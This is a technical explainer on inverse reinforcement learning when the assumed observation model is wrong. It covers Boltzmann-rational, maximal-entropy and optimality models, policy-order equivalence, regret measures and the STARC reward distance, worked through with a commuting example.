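# Judging whether an inferred reward function is sound when the observation model is wrong

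## Inferring rewards from behaviour with a wrong model

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, though economists had studied a close relative, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. The method produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a person can take to represent what that person wants.

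Biologists have used the method to study animals. Engineers use it when they cannot write a reward by hand. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention a robot arm that should grasp things safely and a language model that should always stay polite. For tasks like these, it is extremely hard to write a reward that leaves no unintended way to score well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify Google Maps as the largest published application so far. Its researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

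The learner (the algorithm that infers the reward) has to assume how behaviour depends on reward, and that assumption is always partly false. Whether the inferred reward is still sound, meaning close enough to the true one for its intended use, depends on how the error in that assumption affects the inference. For example, a reward that is wrong about travellers is good enough for planning routes if the routes improve, but not for finding out what a person really values.

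### A commute as a decision problem

Most of this research describes behaviour as a Markov decision process. For example, a commuter starts the morning at home and can walk to the office or take the bus. Walking always gets the commuter there, but the bus does so only three times in four. Otherwise it stops at a bridge, which is no nearer to the office than home is, and the commuter has to walk from there. Home, bridge and office are the *states*, walking and taking the bus are the *actions*, and the three-in-four chance is a *transition probability*. The notation τ(s' | s, a) means the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each step. Here it is −2 for walking from home or the bridge, −1 for a bus ride wherever it ends, and 0 once the commuter is at work.

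A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return J adds up the rewards it can expect, and counts later ones for less:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The *discount rate* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, always walking has a return of −2, and always taking the bus has a return of −1 + 0.25 × 0.9 × (−2) = −1.45, so the bus is better. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to find a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the rewards, here −1 and −2, from the commuter's habits.

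### Three models of how people choose

To go backwards the learner needs an *observation model*, a rule by which a reward function produces the behaviour that the learner sees. (Papers on demonstrations call it a behavioural model.) Nearly all algorithms use one of three, and all three start from the long-run value of an action. The optimal value Q* is what an action brings if the person chooses perfectly from then on:

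Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max_b Q*(s', b) ]

For the commuter at home, Q* is −1.45 for the bus and −2 for walking.

Under the *optimality* model the person takes only actions with the highest Q*. This commuter would never walk from home. People do make mistakes, so many algorithms use the *Boltzmann-rational* model instead, in which better actions are only more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

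The parameter β sets how strongly the choice depends on the value. At β = 2 the commuter takes the bus on three mornings out of four, and at β = 10 on about 996 out of 1,000.

The *maximal causal entropy* model changes what the person is trying to do. Here the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with H for the entropy of the action probabilities and α for the weight of the bonus:

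E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

The solution has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" value in place of Q*:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s', b) / α) ]

The two models agree on the commute as it stands because the commuter has a real choice only at home. Adding a second, equally long path at the bridge does not improve the available reward, but it raises the soft value of standing at the bridge by α log 2. With α = 0.5, the commuter then takes the bus on 78 mornings in a hundred instead of 75. Skalse and Abate (2024) offer one defence of this as psychology in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person with limited powers of planning, they point out, may well avoid plans that one slip would ruin, and take the direct train over a slightly faster route with tight connections.

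Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. As Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that the person always takes the best action, but that part of the reward varies at random from day to day and the observer cannot see it. If those hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look exactly like those of someone with a taste for randomness. So even if the formula fits the behaviour perfectly, the observer cannot tell from the fit whether the commuter who walks one morning in four is making a mistake.

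### One rule makes the data, another reads them

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a compact form. Call the true reward function R*. Some rule g turns it into behaviour, so the learner sees g(R*). The learner assumes a rule f, and settles on a reward R_h that would have produced the same behaviour if f were true:

f(R_h) = g(R*)

When f and g differ, f is *misspecified*. The equation describes a learner with unlimited data, so it leaves out sampling error. This simplification is useful because any error left in R_h is one that more observations will not fix. The outputs of f and g can be policies, but they can also be other data, such as a person's rankings of different trips.

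If a commuter acts with β = 2 but the learner assumes β = 1, the commuter's choices are more decisive than the learner's model predicts. The learner therefore infers stronger preferences, and every reward comes out doubled. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this holds in general for the entropy model, where an expert whose randomness differs from the assumed level looks like an expert with a rescaled reward. This is one of the mildest forms of misspecification, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank.

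Sometimes the equation has no solution. If f allows only one fixed action in each state, no reward function can explain a commuter who walks on some mornings and rides on others. The result then depends on the details of the algorithm. Skalse and Abate therefore require that g never produce behaviour that is impossible under f.

### Ambiguity is a different problem

Suppose now that f is exactly right. The learner still cannot pin down one reward function. Change two numbers in the commute: a bus ride that ends at the bridge scores −0.1 instead of −1, and the walk from the bridge scores −3 instead of −2. A bad morning is now worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.8. Before the change it was worth −1 + 0.9 × (−2), which is also −2.8. This is *potential shaping*, which moves reward earlier or later along a path by giving each state a potential Φ:

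R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)

(Here Φ is 1 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere.) Scoring a bus ride −0.75 when it gets through and −1.75 when it does not also does not change behaviour, because the bus gets through three times in four and the average is still −1. Shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same is called *S'-redistribution*.

Skalse and Abate proved that for the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, these two changes and their combinations account for all the ambiguity. The optimality model leaves the reward much more ambiguous because it shows only which actions are best. For example, a commuter who always takes the bus might assign walking from home a penalty of 2 or 200.

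The rewards that explain the data equally well under the assumed model form the *feasible set*, and one member of it is almost comically easy to find. Take the observed probability of each action and set

R_h(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

Under the maximal causal entropy model, dividing these rewards by α and exponentiating gives back the probabilities, which sum to 1 in every state. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the term for the future is 0 in every state, and the model reproduces π exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bases its method on this observation. For the commuter with α = 0.5, the rewards are −0.14 for the bus, −0.69 for walking from home and 0 for walking from the bridge. Taken literally, the 0 would mean that the commuter does not mind walking from the bridge at all, but the commuter had no other option there.

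This does no harm as long as the buses run as before. But suppose the bus company shortens the line so that every bus ends at the bridge. Under the true reward, the commuter should now walk from home, which gives −2, rather than take the bus, which gives −2.8. Under the logarithmic reward, taking the bus is still better. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that nobody can tell apart in one environment may predict different behaviour in another.

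When f is right, the feasible set contains R* and any other rewards that would produce the same behaviour. Misspecification changes the set to the rewards R_h that satisfy f(R_h) = g(R*), which may not include R*. The learner can reduce ambiguity by observing the same person in a second environment with sufficiently different transition probabilities, or by knowing some of the rewards beforehand, but neither corrects a wrong f. To reduce ambiguity, economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. This adds another assumption, and Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits perfectly.

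The logarithm trick also shows why good fit is weak evidence that an inferred reward is sound. The maximal causal entropy model can explain *any* policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, whatever process produced it, and Skalse and Abate show the same for the Boltzmann-rational model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore distinguishes behavioural misspecification, a wrong account of how the person decides, from statistical misspecification, a class of functions too simple to represent the behaviour. An example of the statistical kind is an analyst predicting a commuter's bus rides from temperature alone when the commuter is reacting to rain. This kind tends to show up as poor predictions, and a richer class of functions can fix it. Behavioural misspecification, the concern here, can be present even when the fit is perfect.

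*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention, who may plan without noticing everything on the road. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that they see it all. It may still find a reward that looks sensible and fits their behaviour, for instance by adding a bonus for driving over ice, because a driver who overlooks the ice can take the same path as one who enjoys driving over it.

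### How the standard models are known to fail

All three standard models discount exponentially, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. Experiments going back to the economist Richard Thaler's in 1981 suggest that people discount more nearly hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more slowly. Someone may take a small sum today over a larger one next week, yet prefer the larger sum when both are a year further off. Exponential discounting can't produce that reversal with any single γ. The optimality and Boltzmann-rational models also rank actions by expected return alone, so they treat a person as indifferent between a sure reward and a gamble with the same average. Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg, and later Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, documented that people are often not indifferent.

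People also repeat their errors. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person with three routes to work who takes route A four days in a row although route B is better. A Boltzmann model over whole journeys treats this habit as noise that is independent from day to day, so even given the reward, it confidently predicts route B for day five. Laidlaw and Dragan found that in some environments this kind of model predicts people no better than a random baseline. Their replacement is a distribution over policies, proportional to exp(β J(π)), so one day's choice helps predict the next. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, it predicted real people far better than the Boltzmann model did. The replacement still assumes that people are close to optimal.

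Skalse and Abate cite *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) for measured differences between human and synthetic demonstrators. In this Google study, which trained more than 500,000 agents, some agents learned from people operating a simulated hand to open a door or hammer a nail, and others learned from trained software doing the same. People stopped to think, so in the same state they would sometimes idle and sometimes act. Their actions may also have depended on more than the current state, and some people may have stopped before the door was fully open. The algorithm settings that worked best on synthetic data were often not the best on human data, so the two kinds of data differ in ways that matter to learning. The study does not establish how wrong an inferred reward would be, because it measured imitation and only two of its tasks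 had usable human data.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) comes closer to the question, though its test case is deliberately extreme. In the demonstrations for a pick-and-place task, the demonstrator only gestured towards the goal and never picked up or put down anything. A learner trained on examples to map behaviour to rewards scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward. Every imitation method in the comparison scored zero or less. A gesture is not even an attempt at the task, so this case is much more extreme than a slightly wrong β.

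Researchers have responded with better models, some of which include hyperbolic discounting or attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate doubt that this work will ever produce a fully correct model, because a complete account of how preferences become behaviour would answer most of the main questions of cognitive science. One can still hope to find out how much error in f a learner can tolerate.

### What a criterion has to settle

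Judging whether R_h is "close enough" to R* requires deciding what counts as an error in a reward function. Numerical distance is a poor measure. If all the commuter's rewards are multiplied by 100, the distance from the original is enormous, though the commuter wants exactly the same things. Flipping every sign in a reward function with tiny values barely changes it numerically but reverses the preferences it represents. Skalse and Abate raise this objection to a 2023 analysis by Hong and colleagues, which measured reward error by numerical distance, and use two alternatives. One sorts reward functions into classes, such as those that rank all policies in the same order, and counts R_h as correct if it is in the same class as R*. The other uses a distance linked to regret, the return that someone loses by acting on the wrong reward.

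Their central definition has two versions, one using a distance d between rewards and the other using classes of rewards. In the distance version, the model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if f(R_h) = g(R*) always implies that d(R_h, R*) is at most ε. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that g never produces data that f rules out, and that the inferred reward is within ε of the true one when the data do come from f. The class version replaces "within ε" with "in the same class".

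This definition specifies a particular pair of rules but does not measure how far apart they are. Other criteria do, by comparing either the policies that f and g produce or their parameters, and these two comparisons can give very different results. If the commuter's β is 20 and the learner assumes 10, the parameter and the inferred reward are both off by a factor of two, but the predicted share of bus rides changes by less than half a percentage point. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead measures the demonstrator's error, as the most value the demonstrator loses under the true reward in any of the environments considered.

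A criterion must also specify which rewards its guarantee covers. Both versions of the definition require it to hold for every possible R*, which can seem too strict if nobody would ever have many of those rewards. Skalse and Abate show that when some rewards are ruled out, positive results still hold, but negative ones sometimes don't. For example, if the reward for a bus ride may not depend on where the bus ends up, S'-redistribution can't change it. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it and the learner returns only rewards that satisfy it too. A weaker criterion would require a good result with high probability, given some distribution over true rewards.

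In the version with classes, the learner cannot make up for a wrong model by how it chooses among the feasible rewards, because the side condition on f already puts them all in one class.

### An example with three options

A much smaller problem than the commute is enough to compare the criteria. It has one state and three options, with true rewards R* = (3, 2, 0). A learner that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 observes someone choose many times. Depending on the true rule g, it may see quite different choice frequencies and therefore infer quite different rewards.

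| Reward function | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice frequencies that fit it at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* (true) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 25.9%, 70.5%, 3.5% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 70.5%, 3.5%, 25.9% |
| C | 7 | 5 | 1 | 87.9%, 11.9%, 0.2% |

Candidate A could come from a person who takes the second option out of habit, although they would enjoy the first more. B fits a person who for some reason chooses the third option over the second. C fits a person who follows the true reward with β = 2. The learner would then infer (6, 4, 0), or those numbers with any constant added to all three, because adding the same constant to every option doesn't change the choice frequencies. C is (6, 4, 0) with 1 added to each number.

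## Judging by policy equivalence

A reward function ranks policies by their expected return, so one natural way to judge an inferred reward is to compare its ranking with the true one. Skalse and Abate do this in two versions. In the weaker version, the inferred reward passes if it has the same *optimal policies* as the true reward, meaning exactly the same set of best ones. In the stronger version, it must have the same *policy order*:

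J₁(π) > J₁(π') exactly when J₂(π) > J₂(π'), for every pair of policies π and π'

Two rewards that rank policies in the same order have the same optimal policies, so any reward that passes the stronger test also passes the weaker one.

In the example with three options, the true rewards are (3, 2, 0). Candidate A, (2, 3, 0), fails both tests because it ranks the second option highest. Candidate B, (3, 0, 2), passes only the weaker test because it ranks the correct option highest but places the third above the second. Candidate C, (7, 5, 1), passes both tests.

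A reward function can rank the three options correctly and still fail the stronger test, because policies include mixtures of options. The rewards (3, 1, 0) are an example. Under the true rewards, always taking the second option yields 2, while tossing a coin between the first and third yields 1.5 on average. Under (3, 1, 0), the coin toss still averages 1.5, but the second option yields only 1, so the ranking reverses. Candidate C avoids this problem because it doubles the true reward and adds 1, which changes the value of every mixture in the same way and preserves the ranking.

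Whether B is good enough depends on how well someone can optimise it. Anyone who finds B's best option loses nothing, but reinforcement learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to preserve the whole order of policies. For example, inferred rewards of (3, 0, 2.99) would pass the weaker test, but an algorithm that comes within 0.01 of the optimum might settle on the third option, which is the worst under the true reward.

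### Changes that do no harm

Three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the policy order. One is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. The added terms cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. If Φ is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere, walking from home scores −3 instead of −2 and any bus ride scores −2 instead of −1. The two policies' returns become −3 and −2.45, each 1 lower than before. In a problem with one state, shaping can only add the same constant to every option. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 produces the constant 1 added in candidate C.

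*S'-redistribution*, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues introduced, keeps the average reward of each action the same:

E[ R'(s, a, S') ] = E[ R(s, a, S') ], with S' drawn from τ(· | s, a)

The reward for an impossible step does not enter the average, so it can take any value. For example, a walk from home never ends at the bridge, so giving that step a reward of a million does not change the average.

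*Positive scaling* replaces R with cR for some c > 0. With c = 2, the commuter's returns of −2 and −1.45 become −4 and −2.9.

If only the optimal policies matter, much larger changes are harmless. An *optimality-preserving transformation* starts by giving each state any new value ψ(s). It then sets the new rewards so that

E[ R'(s, a, S') + γ ψ(S') ] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a was optimal in s under the old reward. The old optimal actions thus achieve the new value and all others fall short of it. For the commute, set ψ to 5 at home and 0 at the bridge and the office. Bus rides must then average 5, walking from the bridge must score 0, and walking from home can score anything below 5. The new reward describes someone who adores buses, but taking the bus is still the best choice. Candidate B is an optimality-preserving transformation of the true reward too. With γ = 0.9 and ψ = 30,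 the first option gives 3 + 27 = 30, while the others give 27 and 29.

### Why no other change preserves the order

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards have the same policy order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The cancellation above and the definitions of the other two changes show that all three preserve the policy order. The converse requires showing that no other kind of change preserves it.

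The proof counts how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the actions' average rewards, so it is a linear function of the counts. The policies that give every action a positive probability fill a solid region in the space of counts. If two linear functions rank all the points of a solid region in the same way, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

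J₁ = a J₂ + b, with a > 0

Scaling the reward produces a, and shaping it produces b. The remaining step is to show that two rewards with identical returns for every policy differ only by shaping and redistribution. Redistribution aside, a reward function on |S| states and |A| actions consists of |S| × |A| average rewards. The counts span |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 dimensions, so the rewards can change in |S| − 1 independent directions without affecting any policy's return. Shaping whose average potential at the start is zero also changes the rewards in exactly |S| − 1 independent directions, so it accounts for all of them.

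None of the three changes depends on where the person starts. So if two rewards rank policies in the same order for one distribution of starting states, they do so for every other distribution, provided the person can reach all the states.

### What counts as robust

Write R₁ ≡ R₂ when two rewards belong to the same class, whichever of the two tests defines the classes. In this notation, the class version of Skalse and Abate's definition calls f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

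- **If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.** Here R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is the one the learner infers.
- **Every output of g is also a possible output of f.** Strictly, this excludes a Boltzmann-rational learner watching a commuter who never walks. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat "never" as "very rarely", which would make the condition unnecessary for them.
- **If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.** The learner finds the right class when its model is correct.
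- **f ≠ g.**

The definition requires the learner to do well on data from f, even though the data actually come from g, because this excludes learners that succeed only by luck. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with four rewards. Rewards 1 and 2 are equivalent, and so are 3 and 4, but 2 and 3 are not. Under f, reward 1 leads to behaviour X, rewards 2 and 3 both lead to Y, and reward 4 leads to Z. Under g, rewards 1 and 2 lead to X, and rewards 3 and 4 lead to Z. A learner that assumes f always ends up in the right class on data from g, but only because g never produces Y, the one behaviour that f leaves ambiguous.

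### Finding every harmless error

Since g could be any rule at all, nobody can check the definition one rule at a time. Skalse and Abate's central lemma removes the need. Suppose f finds the right class whenever it is correct. Then f is robust to g exactly when f ≠ g and

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is some transformation that keeps every reward in its class. In other words, the person acts just as f predicts for a different but equivalent reward.

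To prove this, suppose first that g(R) = f(t(R)). Then every output of g is also an output of f. If the true reward is R₂ and the learner infers R₁, then f(R₁) = g(R₂) = f(t(R₂)). Rewards with the same output under f are equivalent, so R₁ ≡ t(R₂). Since t keeps R₂ in its class, R₁ ≡ R₂.

Suppose instead that f is robust to g. For any reward R, f maps at least one reward to the behaviour g(R). Let t(R) be one such reward. Then f(t(R)) = g(R), and because f is robust to g, t(R) ≡ R. So t is the transformation that the lemma needs.

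For example, if a learner assumes β = 1 but observes a commuter with β = 2, t doubles the reward. For any new model of behaviour, we can find all the harmless errors in the same way, by listing the harmless transformations and applying f to the results.

The lemma also shows that a model f has room for error only if it produces different behaviour for some rewards that the criterion treats as equivalent. If f produces the same behaviour for every reward in a class, then f(t(R)) always equals f(R), and no error is harmless. Models that leave less ambiguity therefore tend to be more robust. (Skalse and Abate (2024) remark the opposite, but that conflicts with their own lemma.) A wrong model also cannot recover information that the behaviour lacks, so if g produces the same behaviour for two rewards in different classes, no f is robust to g.

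### How much error each model allows

Applied to the three standard models, the definition and the lemma give very different answers.

| Assumed model | The optimal policies survive if the person... | The policy order survives if the person... |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes, and the optimal ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational with another β |
| Maximal causal entropy | acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | maximises reward plus entropy with another weight α |
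| Optimality | (no error is harmless) | (no error is harmless) |

The Boltzmann-rational model does well on the weaker test because it only needs the person's most likely actions in each state to be the optimal ones. The learner then correctly infers which actions are optimal, whatever the exact probabilities. For example, a person who chooses among the three options with frequencies of 40, 30 and 30 per cent is not Boltzmann-rational for the rewards (3, 2, 0) at any β, since the second and third options are equally likely, but the learner still identifies the best option. The person behind candidate A does not meet this condition, because they take the second option most often out of habit.

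The stronger test allows far fewer errors. Shaping and redistribution do not affect Boltzmann-rational behaviour, so scaling is the only harmless transformation that changes the behaviour. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as multiplying β by c. A wrong β is therefore the only harmless error, and it is harmless however the true β depends on the person's reward function.

However, it must not vary from one state to another. Suppose someone makes one choice in the morning, with 1 point at stake, and another in the evening, with 1.5 points at stake. They choose with β = 2 in the morning and, because they are tired, with β = 1 in the evening. A learner that assumes β = 2 throughout infers stakes of 1 and 0.75. It still identifies the better option both times, so the optimal policies stay the same. But it ranks a morning mistake as worse than an evening one, although the evening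 mistake loses more points, even after discounting at γ = 0.9.

The argument about the policy order is almost the same for the maximal causal entropy model. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing α by c, so a wrong α is the only harmless error. The lemma also determines which errors preserve the optimal policies, but Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to describe those errors.

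They do not include every Boltzmann-rational person, and a Boltzmann-rational learner can also draw the wrong conclusion about an entropy maximiser. Suppose a bus ride gives the commuter a reward of −1.6 instead of −1, so that walking is slightly better, at −2 against −2.05, and that two equally long paths lead from the bridge to the office. With α = 0.5, the choice of paths adds about 0.08 to the soft value of the bus, and an entropy-maximising commuter takes the bus on 51% of mornings. A Boltzmann-rational learner would conclude that the bus is better. This cannot happen in a problem with only one state, such as the three options, because the two models coincide there.

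The optimality model fails each test for a different reason. Its data show only which actions are optimal in each state. With three actions, there are only seven possible answers, one for every non-empty set of actions, but infinitely many policy orders, so even a correct model cannot reveal the order that the stronger test requires. As Skalse and Abate noted in 2024, a single state with two actions is an exception, because the better action determines the whole order. No error is harmless in that case either. On the weaker test, a model that reveals all the optimal actions leaves exactly as much ambiguity as the test allows. Its data do not change with any difference in reward that the test ignores, so by the lemma no error in the model is harmless.

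The choice of model therefore matters even if nobody believes any of the three. Someone who wants only the optimal policies and expects people to take the best action most often has good reason to assume Boltzmann rationality. Taken literally, the optimality model implies that a commuter who occasionally walks is indifferent between walking and taking the bus.

### Learning from rankings of trips

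The definition also applies to people who compare trips instead of making them. The commuter's trips have returns of −1 for a bus that gets through, −2 for walking, and −2.8 for a bus that stops at the bridge. Someone who ranks them without error reveals only their order. If the bus that stops at the bridge had a return of −20, the ranking would be the same, but the expected return of taking the bus would be −5.75 and the commuter should walk. Learning from perfect rankings therefore fails the condition that the learner find the right class when its model is correct, even on the weaker test.

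Noisy comparisons can do better. Suppose the person prefers trip 1 to trip 2 with probability

exp(β G₁) / (exp(β G₁) + exp(β G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the trips' returns. At β = 1 the person then prefers walking to the trip via the bridge 69 per cent of the time if that trip is worth −2.8, and almost always if it is worth −20. The frequency of mistakes reveals how large the differences are. Skalse and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of this kind the remaining ambiguity does not affect the policy order. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

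The lemma also covers a harmless error unrelated to β. Suppose the learner assumes that people compare trips by how they turned out, but this person compares them by how sensible the decisions were. The person then scores both bus trips at −1.45, the value of deciding to take the bus. The learner could explain this with a reward of −1.45 for a bus that gets through and 0.35 for one that stops at the bridge. Their average is −1, as before, so the inferred reward is an S'-redistribution of the true reward and the policy order is unchanged.

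### Why scale is the likely exception

The Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models both preserve the policy order only when the error amounts to a change of scale. Skalse and Abate argue that this is no coincidence, because any useful model in which small changes in the reward lead to small changes in behaviour must respond to scale for at least some rewards. Suppose that multiplying the reward by a positive number never affected behaviour in such a model. As the reward shrank towards zero, the behaviour would stay the same, but it would also have to approach the behaviour for a reward of zero. Every reward would then lead to the same behaviour, making the model useless.

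Counting free numbers gives the same result. Three choice frequencies add up to 1, so two of them are free. The policy order over three options has only one free number. For the true rewards, the order is determined by which options are best and worst and by the second option lying two thirds of the way from the worst to the best. If a model can explain every set of positive frequencies and also identifies the order, the extra number must describe something that doesn't affect the order, most likely scale. In larger problems, behaviour still has exactly one more free number than the policy order.

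This makes scale errors the most natural harmless errors for new models too, but does not prove that they always will be. A model could respond to scale only when the rewards are very close to zero, although Skalse and Abate consider that unnatural. The argument does not apply to the optimality model, because a tiny change in reward can switch that model's behaviour from one action to another.

### Ruling out some rewards

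Skalse and Abate state a theorem that robustness carries over to a smaller set of rewards if the true and inferred rewards both lie in that set and f and g still differ there. The theorem needs a qualification, because the proof assumes that f can still explain everything g produces, which does not follow.

Suppose the permitted rewards all have a gap of exactly 3 between the best and worst of the three options, and a learner that assumes β = 1 watches someone with β = 2. To explain that person's choices, the learner needs a reward with a gap of 6, which the restriction rules out. The wrong β was harmless only when the learner could double the reward. Anyone who restricts the rewards must therefore check again that the model can explain the data. The conditions about inferring the right class still apply.

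Restricting the rewards can also make a harmful error harmless, by excluding the cases where it does damage. For example, a person might usually be Boltzmann-rational but panic when the stakes are enormous. The panic does not matter if no permitted reward has enormous stakes. But the learner can recover the policy order only if the person still looks Boltzmann-rational, at some β, for each reward that remains. No restriction makes an error harmless for a learner that assumes optimality and sees all the optimal actions, because two rewards with the same order always give it the same data.

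Some restrictions remove less ambiguity than they seem to. If the reward for a bus ride may not depend on where the bus ends up, neither S'-redistribution nor shaping that treats the bridge differently from the office can satisfy the restriction on its own, but the two combined can. Shaping with a potential of 1 at the bridge raises the reward for ending up there by 0.9, and redistribution then spreads that increase over all bus rides. Each ride now has a reward of −0.775, and walking from the bridge has a reward of −3. The bus still has a return of −1.45.

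A restriction can also hold only with high probability, as in Skalse and Abate's example of rewards that are zero for most steps. If the true reward is of this kind with probability 1 − δ, the learner picks such a reward whenever one fits, and f is robust to g on such rewards, then the learner finds the right class with probability at least 1 − δ.

### All or nothing

The main weakness of both tests is that they treat a negligible error and a total reversal alike. Suppose the true rewards are (3, 2, 0) and a learner infers (3, 1.99, 0). Some pairs of mixtures that are almost equally good swap places in the ranking, so the inferred reward fails the stronger test. The rewards (−3, −2, 0), which reverse the ranking of all policies, fail it too.

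The weaker test can even reject a reward that does no harm. Suppose the true rewards are (3, 3, 0) and the person chooses the first option 50 per cent of the time and the second 45 per cent. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that only the first option is optimal. It fails the test because the second option is also optimal under the true reward, yet choosing the first option still earns the maximum reward.

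The Boltzmann-rational model preserves the policy order only when its only error is a wrong β. Any other error puts at least one reward in the wrong equivalence class, but the inferred reward is not necessarily bad. Measuring how bad it is requires a distance between rewards, such as the STARC distance. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong discount rate or slightly wrong transition probabilities would leave the policy order roughly right, but they could not check this using equivalence classes.

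## Judging by regret

Regret is the true return that someone loses by acting on an inferred reward. Unlike the tests of policy equivalence, it distinguishes small errors from serious ones. Suppose the true rewards are (3, 2, 0). Someone who compares two policies using the inferred rewards (3, 1.99, 0) can lose at most a third of one per cent of the gap between the best and worst options. Someone who uses (−3, −2, 0) instead could lose the whole gap.

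### Three ways to count the loss

The simplest version assumes that someone finds the best policy under the inferred reward and follows it. Call that policy π_h, and let J be the return under the true reward. The regret in absolute units is

max J − J(π_h)

where max J is the highest true return of any policy. If a learner wrongly concludes that the commuter should walk, the commuter's return falls from −1.45 to −2, a regret of 0.55. Whether that is a lot depends on the scale of the rewards, which behaviour often leaves unknown. A learner that assumes half the right β doubles every reward, and the apparent regret doubles too. Absolute regret is therefore most useful when a point stands for something outside the model, such as a minute or a pound.

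*Normalised regret* gets rid of the scale by dividing by the gap between the best and worst true returns:

(max J − J(π_h)) / (max J − min J)

Normalised regret is 0 if following the inferred reward loses nothing and 1 if it leads to the worst possible policy. The commuter who walks has a normalised regret of 1, because walking is the worst this commuter can do. But this value depends on how bad the worst policy is. If the commuter could also take a detour with a reward of −100, the same mistake would have a normalised regret of only 0.006, although the commuter would lose just as much. A small normalised regret is therefore not very reassuring when the worst policy is absurdly bad.

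Both formulas assume perfect optimisation. In practice an algorithm may stop early, or someone may use the inferred reward only to choose between two existing plans. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore consider every pair of policies π₁ and π₂ such that π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under the inferred reward. Moving from π₁ to π₂ then looks acceptable. The *worst-case regret* is the largest true loss from any such move, again as a share of the gap:

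max [ J(π₁) − J(π₂) ] / (max J − min J)

Full optimisation is the special case in which π₁ is the best policy under the true reward and π₂ is the best under the inferred one. The worst-case regret is therefore at least as large as the normalised regret after full optimisation.

### Why numerical distance fails

Computing regret requires searching through policies. Measuring the distance between two reward functions would be easier, but it can replace regret only if a small distance means a small regret. The usual L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, doesn't have this property because it depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, the reward function (0.003, 0.002, 0) and its negative are only 0.007 apart.

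### Building the STARC distance

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that remove the harmless differences between two rewards and then measure the differences that remain.

The first step, *canonicalisation*, replaces each reward function with one representative of all the rewards that potential shaping and S'-redistribution can turn it into. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, choose the representative with the smallest L2 distance from a reward of zero everywhere. With three options and one state, this means subtracting the average from each reward, so (3, 2, 0) becomes (1.33, 0.33, −1.67).

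In larger problems another choice is easier to compute. Fix any policy π, let V(s) be its expected return from state s, and set

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ V(S') ] − V(s), with S' drawn from τ(· | s, a)

This is the gain from taking action a once and then going back to π. If the commuter's policy π is always to walk, V(home) and V(bridge) are both −2. The gain from taking the bus from home is then −1 + 0.25 × 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.55, and the gain from every walk is 0. With the shaped rewards, where a bus ride that ends at the bridge scores −0.1 and the walk from there scores −3, the gain from the bus is again 0.55. Skalse and colleagues call this method value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. It needs only samples from the environment, not the transition probabilities.

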